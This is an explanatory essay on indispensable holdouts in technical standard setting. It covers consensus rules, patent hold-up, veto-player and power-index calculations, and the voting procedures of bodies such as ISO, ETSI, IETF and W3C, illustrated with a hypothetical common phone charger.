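# Indispensable holdouts in technical standard setting and what they imply for AI safety standards

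## Standards, consensus and the participant who will not agree

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way to make, measure or do something, such as the dimensions of a bank card, the format of a video file or the tests a toy must pass before sale. Most standards are voluntary. They work because enough companies choose to follow them, and some work only if one particular company or government does. If that party refuses, it is an indispensable holdout, meaning that without it the standard cannot do its job at an acceptable cost and in time to be useful. Engineers and lawyers in telecommunications, internet software and chip-making have dealt with such refusals for decades. People who want safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem, in a field where a few companies train the most capable models and a few others supply the chips and data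 centres.

In a hypothetical country, the companies that sell phones want a common charger, with one plug and one voltage for every handset. All agree except the largest, which makes a third of the phones, has its own plug and earns good money on cables.

### What a standard is and who writes it

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a formal definition of a standard. ISO's *Consumers and Standards*, an introduction for consumer groups, defines it as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. By that definition, the largest phone maker's own plug is not a standard, because no committee agreed on it. Everyday usage is looser. The UK government's *Consultation on Standard Essential Patents* (2025) uses "agreed or established"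 instead of requiring consensus, which would include a plug that every accessory maker copies because so many phones use it.

Formal standards bodies write the standards that meet ISO's definition. ISO is a network of national bodies, one per country, so the phone maker has no seat of its own. Its engineers take part as experts nominated by a national body. ISO describes the result as a double consensus, first among experts and market players during drafting, then among countries when they vote. A company that dislikes a draft can therefore object in the working group and then try to persuade its national body to vote no. The IEC would probably handle the common charger. The International Telecommunication Union covers telecommunications, and Europe has three recognised bodies of its own, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. ISO says an international standard takes about three years on average.

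Companies can also form a consortium to meet a particular market need and write its rules on membership and voting. The willing phone makers could form one next month and approve the common plug without the largest maker taking part, but a third of the phones in the country would still not fit it.

The largest maker could instead license its own plug to everyone. With enough customers, it could make that plug the standard through sales, without a committee's agreement, and the smaller makers would then become the holdouts.

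### When a voluntary standard becomes binding

ISO distinguishes standards from legislation on the grounds that companies can choose whether to follow a standard. A regulator can make a standard compulsory within its jurisdiction by referring to it in a legal text. Malaysia, for example, requires compliance with the standards for 31 categories of household appliance. World trade law makes the same distinction. A Jean Monnet Program course text on the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade describes conformity with standards as voluntary and technical regulations as mandatory.

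The wording of the legal reference matters to a company that dislikes the standard. If the law names one edition, for example by requiring every new phone to follow the 2026 text, the phone maker knows exactly what it has to build, and later changes in the committee do not affect its legal duties until legislators act again. If the law names the latest edition, every revision changes those duties, which gives the maker a strong reason to stay on the committee and resist. A law can also set a goal, such as interchangeable chargers, and instruct the authorities to presume that a product complies if it follows a standard on an official list. The maker may then keep its own plug if it can show that the plug meets the goal by other means, which is hard if the plug fits no other company's phones.

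Lawmakers often leave technical detail to standards bodies because those bodies have the engineers. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) describes how the European Union's AI Act of 2024 delegates much of the detailed rule-making to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. A dispute inside a committee can therefore leave a law without the detail that companies need to follow it.

Contracts and markets can bind a company too. A mobile network might refuse to stock phones without the common plug. Hotels and carmakers might fit only the common socket, so the company's customers start asking why their phones need adapters. This pressure is weakest against the company with the most customers, because hotels and carmakers will usually fit its socket as well.

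How much a refusal hurts also depends on what the standard is for. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) lists both interoperability and consumer protection among the purposes of standards. The shape of the plug is a compatibility standard, and each maker that adopts it gains when others do, because more chargers fit its phones. A limit on how hot the charger may run is a safety standard. Much of the harm it prevents, such as a fire that spreads to the flat next door, would fall on people who neither made nor bought the phone, and this changes what a holdout stands to gain.

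### Consensus, and whose opposition counts

Formal standards bodies work by consensus, which ISO/IEC Guide 2, the shared vocabulary of ISO and the IEC, defines as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity". Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, has the same wording, and ISO/IEC (2026) use it in their Directives, the procedural rules for all their committees. The current edition took effect on 5 October 2026 and contains one common set of rules for both organisations (ISO, 2026).

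Opposition has to be sustained. Under the Directives, the objectors must raise their view at a minuted meeting and maintain it, and the view must be incompatible with what the rest of the committee wants. A complaint about the plug made outside a meeting does not count, nor does an objection raised in March and dropped by June. The issue must also be substantial, such as the voltage rather than the colour of the cable. Finally, the opposition must come from an "important part" of those concerned, but Guide 2 does not specify who is important.

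The largest phone maker is important because of its sales, and a consumer association because it represents the people who will buy the charger. A small firm that makes the only component able to handle the new voltage may matter more than either, and the committee might not realise this until the firm fails to supply the component. ISO sorts participants into seven categories (industry, government, consumers, labour, researchers, testing and certification bodies, and non-governmental organisations) but does not rank them. Under the Directives, the committee's leadership decides case by case which interests count as important.

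If the leaders find that no important interest stands behind an objection, they record it and carry on. Otherwise, they must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they need not succeed, because sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The objector has a right to be heard and may appeal. The idea of sustained opposition no longer applies in the later formal ballots, which have their own thresholds.

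This discretion lets a chair stop a marginal participant from blocking a charger that everyone else wants, but a chair in a hurry could also use it to dismiss the one small firm with test results on overheating as unimportant. In either case, the chair's ruling settles only the text of the standard. The largest phone maker can lose the argument in committee and still sell phones with its own plug after the standard is published.

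### Holdouts and those who resemble them

A holdout is a party that withholds agreement or adoption that others seek, either on principle or to get better terms. The term does not imply blame. Agreeing to a standard and adopting it are separate decisions, so a company may vote for the common plug and never build it, or vote against it and then build it because its customers insist.

Economists often use land to illustrate the holdout problem. *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements*, a paper in the American Economic Review's *Papers and Proceedings*, treats land and radio spectrum as cases in which a buyer must assemble pieces from many self-interested sellers. Suppose a developer needs ten plots that are worth £100,000 each separately and £2 million together. The developer buys nine of them at £120,000 each, spending £1.08 million. If the tenth owner refuses to sell, the developer can resell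 the nine plots for £900,000, losing £180,000. If the tenth owner sells, the site is worth £2 million. The last owner can therefore ask for up to £1.1 million for a plot worth £100,000, because at that price the developer loses the same £180,000 by buying as by giving up.

The last owner's power comes from the timing of the bargaining. In *Holdups and Holdouts*, Miceli and Segerson (2011) point out that the investor in such cases first makes an investment it cannot recover, then bargains over the price of something it still needs. Phone makers that have retooled their factories for the common plug are in a similar position when the largest maker names its conditions. The comparison is imperfect because the land example assumes every plot is necessary, while a charger that fits two thirds of phones may still be worth having. Deciding whether a given holdout is indispensable therefore requires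 a separate test.

According to the assembly paper, no mechanism that fully respects the sellers' property rights can remove the holdout problem. Compulsory purchase is the traditional remedy for land, but it can encourage "wasteful and unfair assemblies". An order to adopt the common plug would carry a similar risk, since it would end even a justified refusal.

Some companies that look like holdouts are only slow adopters. A slow adopter may have accepted a new plug, for example, but still have factories tooled for the old one and a two-year product cycle. Outsiders will find it hard to distinguish from a company that cites its production schedule in order to kill the project. A longer transition period with a fixed end date is a fair test, because a slow adopter will commit to the date and a holdout will probably ask for another extension. Delay inside a committee can do as much damage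 as refusal, because ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months. An international standard can get only one extension, of up to 12 months.

Unlike a holdout, a free rider adopts the standard. It sends no engineers to the committee and pays for none of the testing, yet it sells phones with the common plug. The companies that did the work may resent this, and if too many wait for others to do the work, the standard may never appear. But once the standard exists, each free rider helps it spread.

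The principled objector is a harder case, because a company can object without holding out. If an engineer from the largest maker tells the committee that the plug overheats, and the company then adopts the plug under protest, it has objected but not held out. If it refuses to ship the plug until the committee repairs the fault, it is a holdout on principle, and it may be the only participant that is right. The change that would end the refusal is a better guide to a company's motives than its own account of them. A redesigned contact would satisfy the engineer, whereas a company that is bargaining would still want a share of the cable revenue. Many companies will have both motives at once. ISO and IEC count a country's vote against a draft standard only if technical comments accompany it, so objectors must give reasons that others can check. The rule also gives commercial objectors an incentive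 to present their interests as technical concerns.

### Hold-up and hold-out in patent disputes

Patent lawyers use similar terms for a narrower dispute. A patent is essential if anyone who follows the standard must license it to avoid infringing it. For example, if an inventor held an essential patent on the contacts inside the common plug, anyone making that plug to the standard would need a licence from the inventor. Standards bodies generally ask the owner of an essential patent to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

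An inventor can abuse a patent through hold-up, which the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Standard Essential Patents and Innovation* (2023) defines as demanding a licence fee above a fair and reasonable rate. The demand works best once phone makers have built the patented technology into their products, because the inventor is then like the last landowner whose plot a project needs. An implementer, a company that builds the standard into a product, can commit a different abuse called hold-out. The UK government's *Glossary of terms* defines this as refusing or delaying a licence to avoid royalties or to push the fee below a fair level. Chien's *Holding Up and Holding Out* (2014) uses the term more broadly, for companies that routinely ignore patents because they are unlikely to be caught, and argues that theories based on hold-up alone miss half of the patent system's problems.

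"Hold-out" and "holdout" mean different things despite their similar spelling. A phone maker that practises hold-out has adopted the plug without paying for it, so it is closer to a free rider than to a company that refuses the plug altogether. A patent owner, however, can be a holdout in the general sense. If the owner declines to promise reasonable terms, an ISO or IEC committee cannot write the patented contacts into the standard without permission from the organisation's governing board.

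Hold-up and hold-out are often rival descriptions of one dispute, because the parties disagree about what price is fair. Licence terms are usually confidential, and there is no single method for calculating a FRAND rate. In its 2025 consultation, the UK government reported evidence that only about 25 to 40 per cent of the patents that owners declare essential are essential. It also reported offers from patent owners that exceeded the rates courts later set by between 4 and 500 times. Those offers come from cases that reached a judge, so they probably overstate what happens in ordinary negotiations. Some patent owners told the Intellectual Property Office that the FRAND promise lets implementers stall while the terms are negotiated and litigated, and the Office found no agreement on which conduct amounts to hold-out. A phone maker that rejects a patent owner's first offer may therefore be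 resisting hold-up or engaging in hold-out. Litigating the question can be expensive. A single English case between the patent owner InterDigital and the device maker Lenovo cost the two sides an estimated £31.5 million.

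## How to tell whether a holdout is indispensable

An inventor can stop the common charger by refusing to license the patented contacts inside it, and a large phone maker can stop it by refusing to build it. The inventor's power comes from the patent and the phone maker's from its size, so a remedy for one refusal may not work for the other. Adapters might get around the phone maker's refusal, but an adapter that uses the patented contacts also needs the inventor's licence.

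### Four sources of blocking power

The owner of an essential patent can ask a court to stop anyone who follows the standard without a licence. ETSI counts a patent as essential only if nobody can comply without infringing it on "technical (but not commercial) grounds". JD Supra's *Disclosures of Essential Patents to SDOs* contrasts this wording with the looser definitions of other bodies. Owning an essential patent is therefore different from being indispensable. Suppose engineers could avoid the inventor's patent by plating the contacts with platinum, at twenty times the price. The patent is not essential under ETSI's definition, yet phone makers may have no affordable way to do without the inventor. The owner of an essential patent may also be easy to replace while the standard is still a draft, because the committee can choose another design. When an owner refuses a licence before publication,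 the first step under ETSI (2022) is to check whether a viable alternative technology exists.

Implementers can block a standard by declining to implement it, even if the rules give them no veto. In *Chipset support is a good argument* (2009), Ian Hickson, editor of the HTML5 specification for web pages, answered a critic who accused him of handing browser makers a veto. He replied that they had one regardless, since a specification that nobody implements "is fiction". He estimated that a browser maker begins to matter at about one per cent of users. The threshold for phone chargers would be much higher, since a hotel can tolerate a few guests whose phones do not fit its chargers.

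A sole supplier may have no patents and sell nothing to the public. The small firm that makes the only component able to handle the charger's voltage gets its bargaining power from equipment and know-how that others would need years to copy.

Governments can use the law to stop willing companies from complying with a standard, by banning a product, withholding an approval or forbidding an export. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) uses the title term for the actors who must agree before a country can change a policy. Some have this power under the constitution, such as the president, the House and the Senate in the United States, and others have it through politics, such as the parties in a governing coalition. A government's consent to a standard may therefore require the agreement of several actors within it.

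One party can hold several of these powers at once. A component maker often owns patents on its component.

### Three questions to ask about a refusal

Anyone who says that a party is indispensable should be able to say whether the standard works without it, how much money and time a substitute would take, and what the party loses by staying out. The first two answers establish whether the party is indispensable, and the third helps predict how long it will keep refusing.

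Whether a standard can work without a particular holdout depends on what the standard is for. A common charger that fits two thirds of phones is worth having for a family with two phones of different makes, but it may be useless to an airport that wants to replace every socket in the building. The charger's supporters have to decide how much coverage they need before they ask who can block it.

European competition law has a strict test for whether an asset has substitutes. In *Bronner*, a 1998 case about the home delivery of newspapers, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide when a dominant company must let competitors use something it owns. According to the summary in *Android Auto* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2025), the asset is indispensable only if competitors have no alternative, even a less advantageous one, and if technical, legal or economic obstacles make it impossible or unreasonably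 difficult to create one, alone or together with others. An economic obstacle counts only if the alternative would not be viable on a scale comparable to the dominant company's. So if no phone maker can afford a second component factory but four of them could share one, the existing component firm is not indispensable under this test.

The test is strict because it limits a company's freedom to choose its partners. The Court has since relaxed it for some platforms. As Chilling Competition's *Case C-233/23 Android Auto II* (2025) points out, the Court did not require indispensability in its *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025, about access to Google's software for car screens, even though the ruling could oblige a company to change how its platform works. *Landmark judgment in refusal to deal doctrine* argues that courts should not extend the ruling beyond digital platforms. Where the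 ruling applies, a holdout cannot defend its refusal by showing that others could manage without access.

The test in *Bronner* gives a yes-or-no answer, but people negotiating a standard need to know how much a holdout can demand. Suppose the common charger would save the willing phone makers £40 million a year for ten years, and a second source of the component would cost £60 million and take three years to build. Leaving interest aside, doing without the existing supplier would cost them £60 million for the factory and £120 million in lost savings, or £180 million in total. That is the most the supplier can extract above an ordinary price by refusing. Two thirds of it comes from delay. If the makers had started on the factory two years before the supplier refused, the refusal would cost them only the £40 million they lose in the remaining year.

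The supplier also has to consider its own revenue. If it sells 70 per cent of its output to those same phone makers, it can hardly refuse them for three years. In a critical review of research on vetoes in politics, Ganghof (2003) describes the common premise that an actor with a veto will use it to further her own interests. Predictions based on that premise are only as good as the analyst's knowledge of those interests, and a company has a strong incentive to misstate them.

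### Veto players, the core and the power index

Cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve by acting together, turns the coverage question into a calculation. In a simple game, every coalition of players either wins (value 1) or loses (value 0). Here a coalition wins if its members can make the standard work. *The power of the largest player* (2018) defines a veto player as one that belongs to every minimal winning coalition, which is a winning coalition that would lose if any one member left. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's lecture slides, *The Core*, use an equivalent definition that is easier to apply. A player has a veto if all the other players together would lose without it.

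Suppose four firms sell all the phones in a country. Firm A has 45 per cent of the market, B has 30, C has 15 and D has 10, and a common charger works only if firms with at least 80 per cent of the market adopt it. Without A the others have 55 per cent, and without B they have 70, so A and B are veto players. Without C the others have 85 per cent, and without D they have 90, so neither C nor D has a veto. The minimal winning coalitions are A, B and C, with 90 per cent, and A, B and D, with 85. A quicker test is whether a firm has more than 20 per cent of the market. Any firm that does has a veto, because the others together have less than 80 per cent.

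The core is the set of ways to divide the gains from cooperation that no coalition could improve on by acting alone. A, B and C can make the charger work without D, so they would do better to leave D out unless they already receive the whole gain. D therefore gets nothing in the core. C also gets nothing, because A, B and D can make the charger work without C. The core consists of every split of the gain between A and B, including those in which one of them takes everything. Jackson and colleagues give the general theorem that the core is empty if there is no veto player, and that otherwise everyone except the veto players gets zero.

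Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced a less drastic measure in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). In the charger example, it assumes that the firms sign up one at a time in random order. The firm whose signature brings the total to 80 per cent is pivotal, and its Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that happens. Four firms can sign in 24 orders. C is pivotal only when A and B have signed and D has not, which occurs in two orders (A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D). D is also pivotal in two. A and B share the other 20 equally, because the total cannot reach 80 per cent without both of them. A and B therefore have an index of 5/12 each, and C and D have 1/12 each. A has the same power to block as B, although it sells 50 per cent more phones.

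Small changes in the threshold rearrange all of this.

| Coverage needed | Veto players | Index for A, B, C and D | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 per cent | none | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | empty |
| 60 per cent | A | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0 | everything to A |
| 80 per cent | A and B | 5/12, 5/12, 1/12, 1/12 | any split between A and B |
| 95 per cent | all four | 1/4 each | any split among the four |

At 60 per cent B loses its veto, since A and C reach 60 without it. B and C then have the same index, although B is twice the size, and D's signature never makes a difference. At 55 per cent, whatever the deal, some of the firms could do better by making a different one. For example, if B, C and D adopt the charger and share the whole gain, A can offer a better two-firm deal to whichever of them got least. A dispute over whether B is indispensable may therefore depend on whether the charger needs 60 per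 cent coverage or 80, which is a question for engineers and market researchers.

The index and the core disagree about C and D at the 80 per cent threshold because A and B need only one of the two and can make them compete. If C and D agree to sign together or not at all, they become a single player with 25 per cent. The coalition then needs all three players, so each has an index of 1/3, double the 1/6 that C and D had between them. Checking the companies one by one would miss the pair's power to block, because neither C nor D can block anything alone.

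Market share measures only one of the four sources of power. Another can be included by adding an inventor, E, who holds an essential patent and sells no phones. The charger now needs both 80 per cent coverage and E's licence. Real voting rules also combine conditions. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) describes the Council's qualified majority rule as a combination of three weighted voting games. With E in the game, the index is 3/10 each for A, B and E, and 1/20 each for C and D, so E has as much blocking power as a company with 45 per cent of the market.

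A simple game leaves out the content of the standard and treats each firm as either wanting a charger or not. Tsebelis accounts for content with the winset, the set of outcomes that all the veto players prefer to the status quo. In the earlier example of four firms and an 80 per cent threshold, suppose that C and D will accept any charger. A prefers a charger of between 20 and 40 watts to having no common charger, and B prefers one of between 35 and 60. The winset then runs from 35 to 40 watts. If A, whose favourite is 30, can make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, it will propose 35. B, whose favourite is 50, would propose 40. A third veto player that insisted on at least 45 watts would make the winset empty. In Tsebelis's theory, change becomes harder as veto players become more numerous, their preferences move further apart and each becomes more united internally. The proposer has most influence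 when the winset is large.

### Consensus as a war of attrition

In many committees neither side can impose its draft, and each can wait for the other to give in. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model this as a war of attrition, in which delay hurts both sides and the first to concede loses. They also assume that neither side can pay the other to agree. The core rests on the assumption that the winners can divide the gains as they like, but standards bodies discourage payments between companies. Such payments might break competition law, and they would tempt companies to submit weak proposals in order to be bought off.

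In the model, two sponsors each have a proposal, and each knows the quality of its own but not its rival's. Neither gains anything until one concedes, and both prefer either proposal to none. If a proposal of quality *q* wins, its sponsor receives *W* times *q* and the loser receives *L* times *q*, where *W* is larger than *L*. Farrell and Simcoe define vested interest as *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*, which measures how much more, proportionally, a sponsor gets from winning than from losing to an equally good proposal.

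The sponsor of a good proposal has more reason to wait, because what it gets by winning depends on the quality of its own proposal, while what it gets by conceding depends on the quality of its rival's. At each moment a sponsor compares the interest it would lose by conceding a little later with the chance that the rival gives up in that time, multiplied by the extra gain from winning. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both sponsors follow the same rule, the sponsor of the worse proposal concedes first, and the better proposal wins after a delay proportional to *v*.

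Waiting can use up much of a standard's value. Let *W* be 2 and *L* be 1, so that *v* is 1, let the discount rate *r* be 10 per cent a year, and let quality be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In Farrell and Simcoe's general solution, the sponsor of a plug of quality *q* then concedes after −(*v*/*r*) × ln(1 − *q*²) years. The sponsor of a plug with quality 0.5 gives up after about 2.9 years, and by then waiting has used up a quarter of the standard's value. The sponsor of a plug with quality 0.8 holds out for about ten years and uses up nearly two thirds. The worst delays therefore come when both plugs are good and the choice between them matters least. If *W* were 1.25, the sponsor of the 0.5 plug would concede within nine months.

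Farrell and Simcoe conclude that ending the contest early is often better. A neutral party that knows nothing about the quality of the plugs can let the weakest proposals drop out and then pick a survivor at random. In the example with *v* equal to 1, the best time to do this is after about 14 months, when any sponsor with a plug below one third in quality has conceded. The neutral party might be a committee member with the deciding vote, a government with a deadline or a customer large enough to start using one of the plugs. If vested interest is strong enough, it is best to pick at random on the first day.

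The model fits some of the evidence. The IEC reported an average development time of 87 months in 1991, and Simcoe's data on the Internet Engineering Task Force link stronger vested interests to slower decisions. But slow technical work would also produce long averages, and the model sorts proposals by quality only under assumptions that may not hold. Large firms can often wait longer than small ones, in which case the outcome depends on endurance rather than quality. Expectations can also decide the outcome, because if everyone believes that one company will never concede, its rival may do best to give in at once. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that IBM may once have had this position in computing and AT&T in American telecommunications.

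The assumption that both sides prefer any standard to none matters most for holdouts. The largest phone maker, which earns money from cables, may prefer that no common charger ever appears. Delay then does it no harm, and its persistence is no evidence of its plug's quality. Even sponsors who want a standard can fail to agree on one. A committee of the engineering association IEEE on ultra-wideband, a short-range radio technology, disbanded after three years because two factions, each with its own consortium, would not compromise.

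### Bluffs, repeated dealings and late substitutes

In the four-firm game nobody can bluff, because everyone knows the market shares and the threshold. In the war of attrition each sponsor hides only the quality of its proposal. Farrell and Simcoe mention an earlier model by David and Monroe in which each side hides how well it would do without a deal, which is closer to what a holdout conceals. A refusal can also have an effect before it happens. Mike Shaver of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disputed a claim that his organisation had vetoed a database feature in HTML5. He wrote that the editors had removed the feature before Mozilla was certain that it would not implement it. The surest way to test a refusal is to start work on the substitute, but that costs money, so coalitions often give way to threats that nobody has tested.

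Both models also treat each standard as a one-time negotiation, but the same companies often meet again. Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150 standards bodies in 2003. A company that blocks the charger in one committee may need its rivals' votes in another, which gives it a reason to concede. That reason holds only if the company expects its rivals to return the favour, and Farrell and Simcoe point out that rivals may not be able to commit to this. Repeated negotiation can also make a company less willing to concede, because a reputation for never conceding helps in later negotiations.

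Finally, the models hold the list of players and the threshold fixed, but a long refusal gives everyone else a reason to change them. Suppose an engineer designs an adapter that lets the common charger work with some of A's phones, which account for 25 of A's 45 percentage points. B, C and D already have 55 per cent between them, so they now reach 80, and A loses its veto even though it still refuses. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists such converters among the main alternatives to agreement, along with competition in the market and following a dominant company or government. A holdout can resist converters too. When Atari built one so that its customers could play games written for Nintendo's console, Nintendo blocked it by asserting intellectual property in an encryption chip that it put into every new game. If A holds similar rights in its socket, it could try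 to block the adapter in the same way.

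## How voting and consensus rules decide what one objection can block

In the four-firm example, the common charger needed a certain share of the market before it was worth having. A standards body has a separate threshold for approving the text, which may differ. Suppose a small laboratory's tests show that the plug overheats above 40 watts, but everyone else on the committee wants to publish. In some bodies the laboratory can block the draft by itself, at least for a time, while in others its vote has little effect.

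### Rough consensus at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the protocols that run the internet, has participants but no members, so nobody can say who would be entitled to vote. Its working groups instead decide by "rough consensus", as judged by the chair. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014, RFC 7282) advises chairs that the group must consider every technical objection and answer it with reasons, but need not change the design to accommodate it.

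A good chair asks who cannot live with a proposal, because asking whether everyone is happy with it mostly brings out preferences. The group examines the objectors' reasons, then either changes the design or explains why the fault is worth accepting. If the objectors are still dissatisfied, the chair decides whether the group has answered their objections and whether the design still meets its technical requirements. The chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal, but only to gauge opinion and start the discussion.

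Under these rules, the laboratory's objection blocks the draft charger standard for as long as the committee ignores its tests. In Resnick's example, a protocol has 100 supporters and a few critics who warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the critics, there is no consensus. But if the charger committee replies that every phone cuts the current at 35 watts, and the chair finds the reply sound, the draft can go ahead even if the laboratory still objects.

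Adding supporters does not strengthen a weak objection either. In another of Resnick's examples, an engineer wants the group to adopt an algorithm that runs especially well on one company's hardware. The other experts explain why they prefer a proven one. The engineer then recruits 100 people, mostly colleagues, to write in support, but none of them can answer the chair's questions. The chair may still declare rough consensus for the proven algorithm, with about five people in favour and 100 against.

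RFC 7282 states principles and does not bind chairs. Older IETF guidance described rough consensus as the group's "dominant view", for which 51 per cent was not enough. One reviewer of the RFC's draft complained in *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) that the draft changed existing practice while appearing only to clarify it. The approach also depends heavily on the chair, who may misread the test results or have an employer with a stake in the answer. An objector can appeal, and a technical error is always a valid ground.

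### Ballots of countries, companies and engineers

At ISO and IEC, a vote replaces the chair's judgement of consensus when a draft standard comes up for approval. The ISO/IEC Directives require at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members (the countries that have undertaken to work on the subject) to be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes to be against. Abstentions do not count.

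A draft fails if it misses either condition. Suppose 24 participating members and 16 other countries vote, and only nine participating members vote against. The negative votes are 22.5 per cent of the total, which is acceptable, but only 62.5 per cent of the participating members are in favour, so the draft fails. If only two other countries vote, seven participating members can defeat the draft, because they are then 27 per cent of the total. The laboratory would therefore have to persuade its own national body and several others to vote no. The committee must respond to the laboratory's comments however the vote goes. When a final draft fails, the committee can revise it, cancel the project or publish a Technical Specification, which is meant for subjects still under development. Companies could then build the charger from the specification even though the standard had failed.

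ETSI also aims for consensus but holds a weighted vote when members cannot agree. Its General Assembly approves a proposal if 71 per cent of the weighted votes cast are in favour (ETSI, 2026). A corporate group with more than €8 billion a year in communications-related turnover has a weight of 29, and a small firm or university has a weight of 3. The laboratory would need nine allies of its own size to outweigh one large manufacturer.

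If a proposed standard fails an ETSI vote, ETSI recounts without the votes of its associate members, which come from outside Europe. If at least 71 per cent of the full members' weighted votes are in favour, ETSI adopts the standard for use within Europe. Associate members can therefore block a standard's adoption worldwide but not within Europe.

National delegations, rather than companies, vote on European Standards, which replace conflicting national standards. France, Germany and Italy have 29 votes each and Malta has 3. The listed countries of the EU and the European Free Trade Association have 343 votes in total, so if all of them vote, 100 votes against a standard will block it. France, Germany and Italy together have 87, and the Netherlands' 13 would bring them to exactly 100.

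3GPP, the partnership of regional standards bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks, also uses a threshold of 71 per cent when consensus fails. Each member has one unweighted vote in its technical groups. A large manufacturer can increase its influence by enrolling several subsidiaries as members, whereas ETSI counts a corporate group only once. Hayes recalls in *Procedures for the New Age* that members had to vote at a physical meeting, in person or by proxy, until 3GPP introduced electronic voting.

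IEEE asks a group of interested people or organisations to vote on each draft. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, at least 75 per cent of them must return a ballot, and 75 per cent of those who vote yes or no must approve. The committee circulates unresolved objections to all the voters, who may then change their votes. The laboratory's results could change the outcome at this point if a quarter of the voters find them convincing. If IEEE publishes the standard anyway, it must tell the remaining objectors in writing that they can appeal (IEEE, 2019).

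### Formal objections at the W3C

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages and browsers, gives a single objector more procedural power than any of the ballots do. Anyone can lodge a formal objection to a decision, however many people support it. The staff first look for a solution to which nobody objects. If they cannot find one, a council drawn mainly from two elected or appointed advisory groups upholds or overrules the objection, voting by simple majority if its members cannot agree.

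The council took over this task from the W3C's Director, a post once held by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web. According to W3C's index of council reports, the council has overruled an objection about a reference to an ISO/IEC standard in a specification for digital credentials, and upheld one about declaring a standard for phone vibration obsolete. Objections take time even when they fail, so the process that came into force in August 2025 adds a stage for settling disputes over a group's charter before the members review it (W3C, 2025).

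| Body | Who decides | Rule for approval | What one objector can do alone | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Working group chair, then the steering group | Rough consensus, without a vote | Hold up the draft until the group answers a technical point | Area director, steering group, Internet Architecture Board |
| ISO and IEC | National bodies | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against | Obtain a response to comments | Parent committee, technical management board, council board |
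| ETSI | Members, or national delegations for European Standards | Consensus, or 71 per cent of weighted votes cast | Cast a vote with a weight of 3 to 29 | Board, General Assembly |
| 3GPP | Member organisations | Consensus, or 71 per cent of votes cast | Prevent full consensus and so prompt a vote | Parent group, Project Coordination Group |
| IEEE | The ballot group for the draft | 75 per cent of ballots returned, and 75 per cent of yes and no votes in favour | Have an objection circulated to all voters | IEEE SA Standards Board |
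| W3C | Working group and member review, then the council | Consensus, with the council ruling on objections | Send the decision to the council | Vote of the members, if 5 per cent of their representatives request it |

An ETSI member must exhaust ETSI's internal appeals before suing the institute. If the member sues and loses, it must reimburse ETSI's reasonable legal costs.

### How commercial conflict slows agreement

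In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) studied how much longer the IETF took to reach consensus because the internet had become a business and companies had more to gain from having their own technology chosen. He measured commercial interest in each working group by the share of email domains on its mailing list over the previous year that ended in .com or .net, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

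The sample is 2,601 drafts from 249 working groups, submitted between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. Commercial groups might be slow simply because they have harder technical problems, so the study uses documents that the IETF labels informational or experimental as a comparison. These go through the same groups and review, but companies have little reason to fight over them because they lack the IETF's endorsement as standards.

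In Simcoe's 2010 manuscript, each additional percentage point of commercial participation lengthens the work on a standard by 7.8 days relative to those other documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight extra months for a typical standard, and the average standard took 774 days. Comparing documents within the same working group lowers the estimate to 5.4 days per point, or a little over five months in all. Allowing for drafts that switch between the two categories raises it to 12.3 days, or about a year, with a wide margin of error.

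The comparison would understate the effect if companies also fought over informational documents. All the working groups followed much the same rule, so we can't learn from the study whether a vote would have been faster. The study does show that commercial delay can occur even when no company has a formal veto.

Some of the delay may be useful. In Simcoe's model, proposals improve while the committee argues, and the argument lasts too long only when companies have a stake in particular technologies and lose by conceding. Earlier drafts of Simcoe's paper found that other documents cite slower standards more often. But important standards might attract both more citations and more conflict, so this is weak evidence that waiting improves them.

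### An objection overruled: encrypted video

In 2017 the W3C considered whether to endorse Encrypted Media Extensions, an interface that lets a web page play copy-protected video through a decryption component in the browser. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and W3C member, objected because laws such as the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act can make it illegal to bypass copy protection. Researchers looking for security flaws in the component might be sued, as might people adapting videos for disabled viewers. The EFF proposed that members promise not to use these laws against such people, but members did not reach consensus on the proposal.

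The Director overruled the objections in July. The EFF then gathered enough support to force a vote of the members, the first such appeal in the W3C's history. Members voted 108 to 57 to uphold the Director's decision, with 20 abstentions. The W3C published the standard on 18 September, and the EFF resigned the same day.

Excluding abstentions, 65 per cent of the votes were in favour. That was enough at the W3C, but ETSI and 3GPP require 71 per cent and IEEE requires 75 per cent. With 35 per cent against, the draft would also have failed an ISO ballot. The comparison is rough, since members might have voted or bargained differently under another rule, but an objection with this much support would normally block a draft at any of those four bodies.

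The EFF could not block the standard in the market either, because the makers of the main browsers had already added the interface. If the objection had succeeded, they would probably have kept the interface without the W3C's endorsement. The EFF resigned from the W3C, but viewers noticed no difference.

### A split award: the codes for 5G

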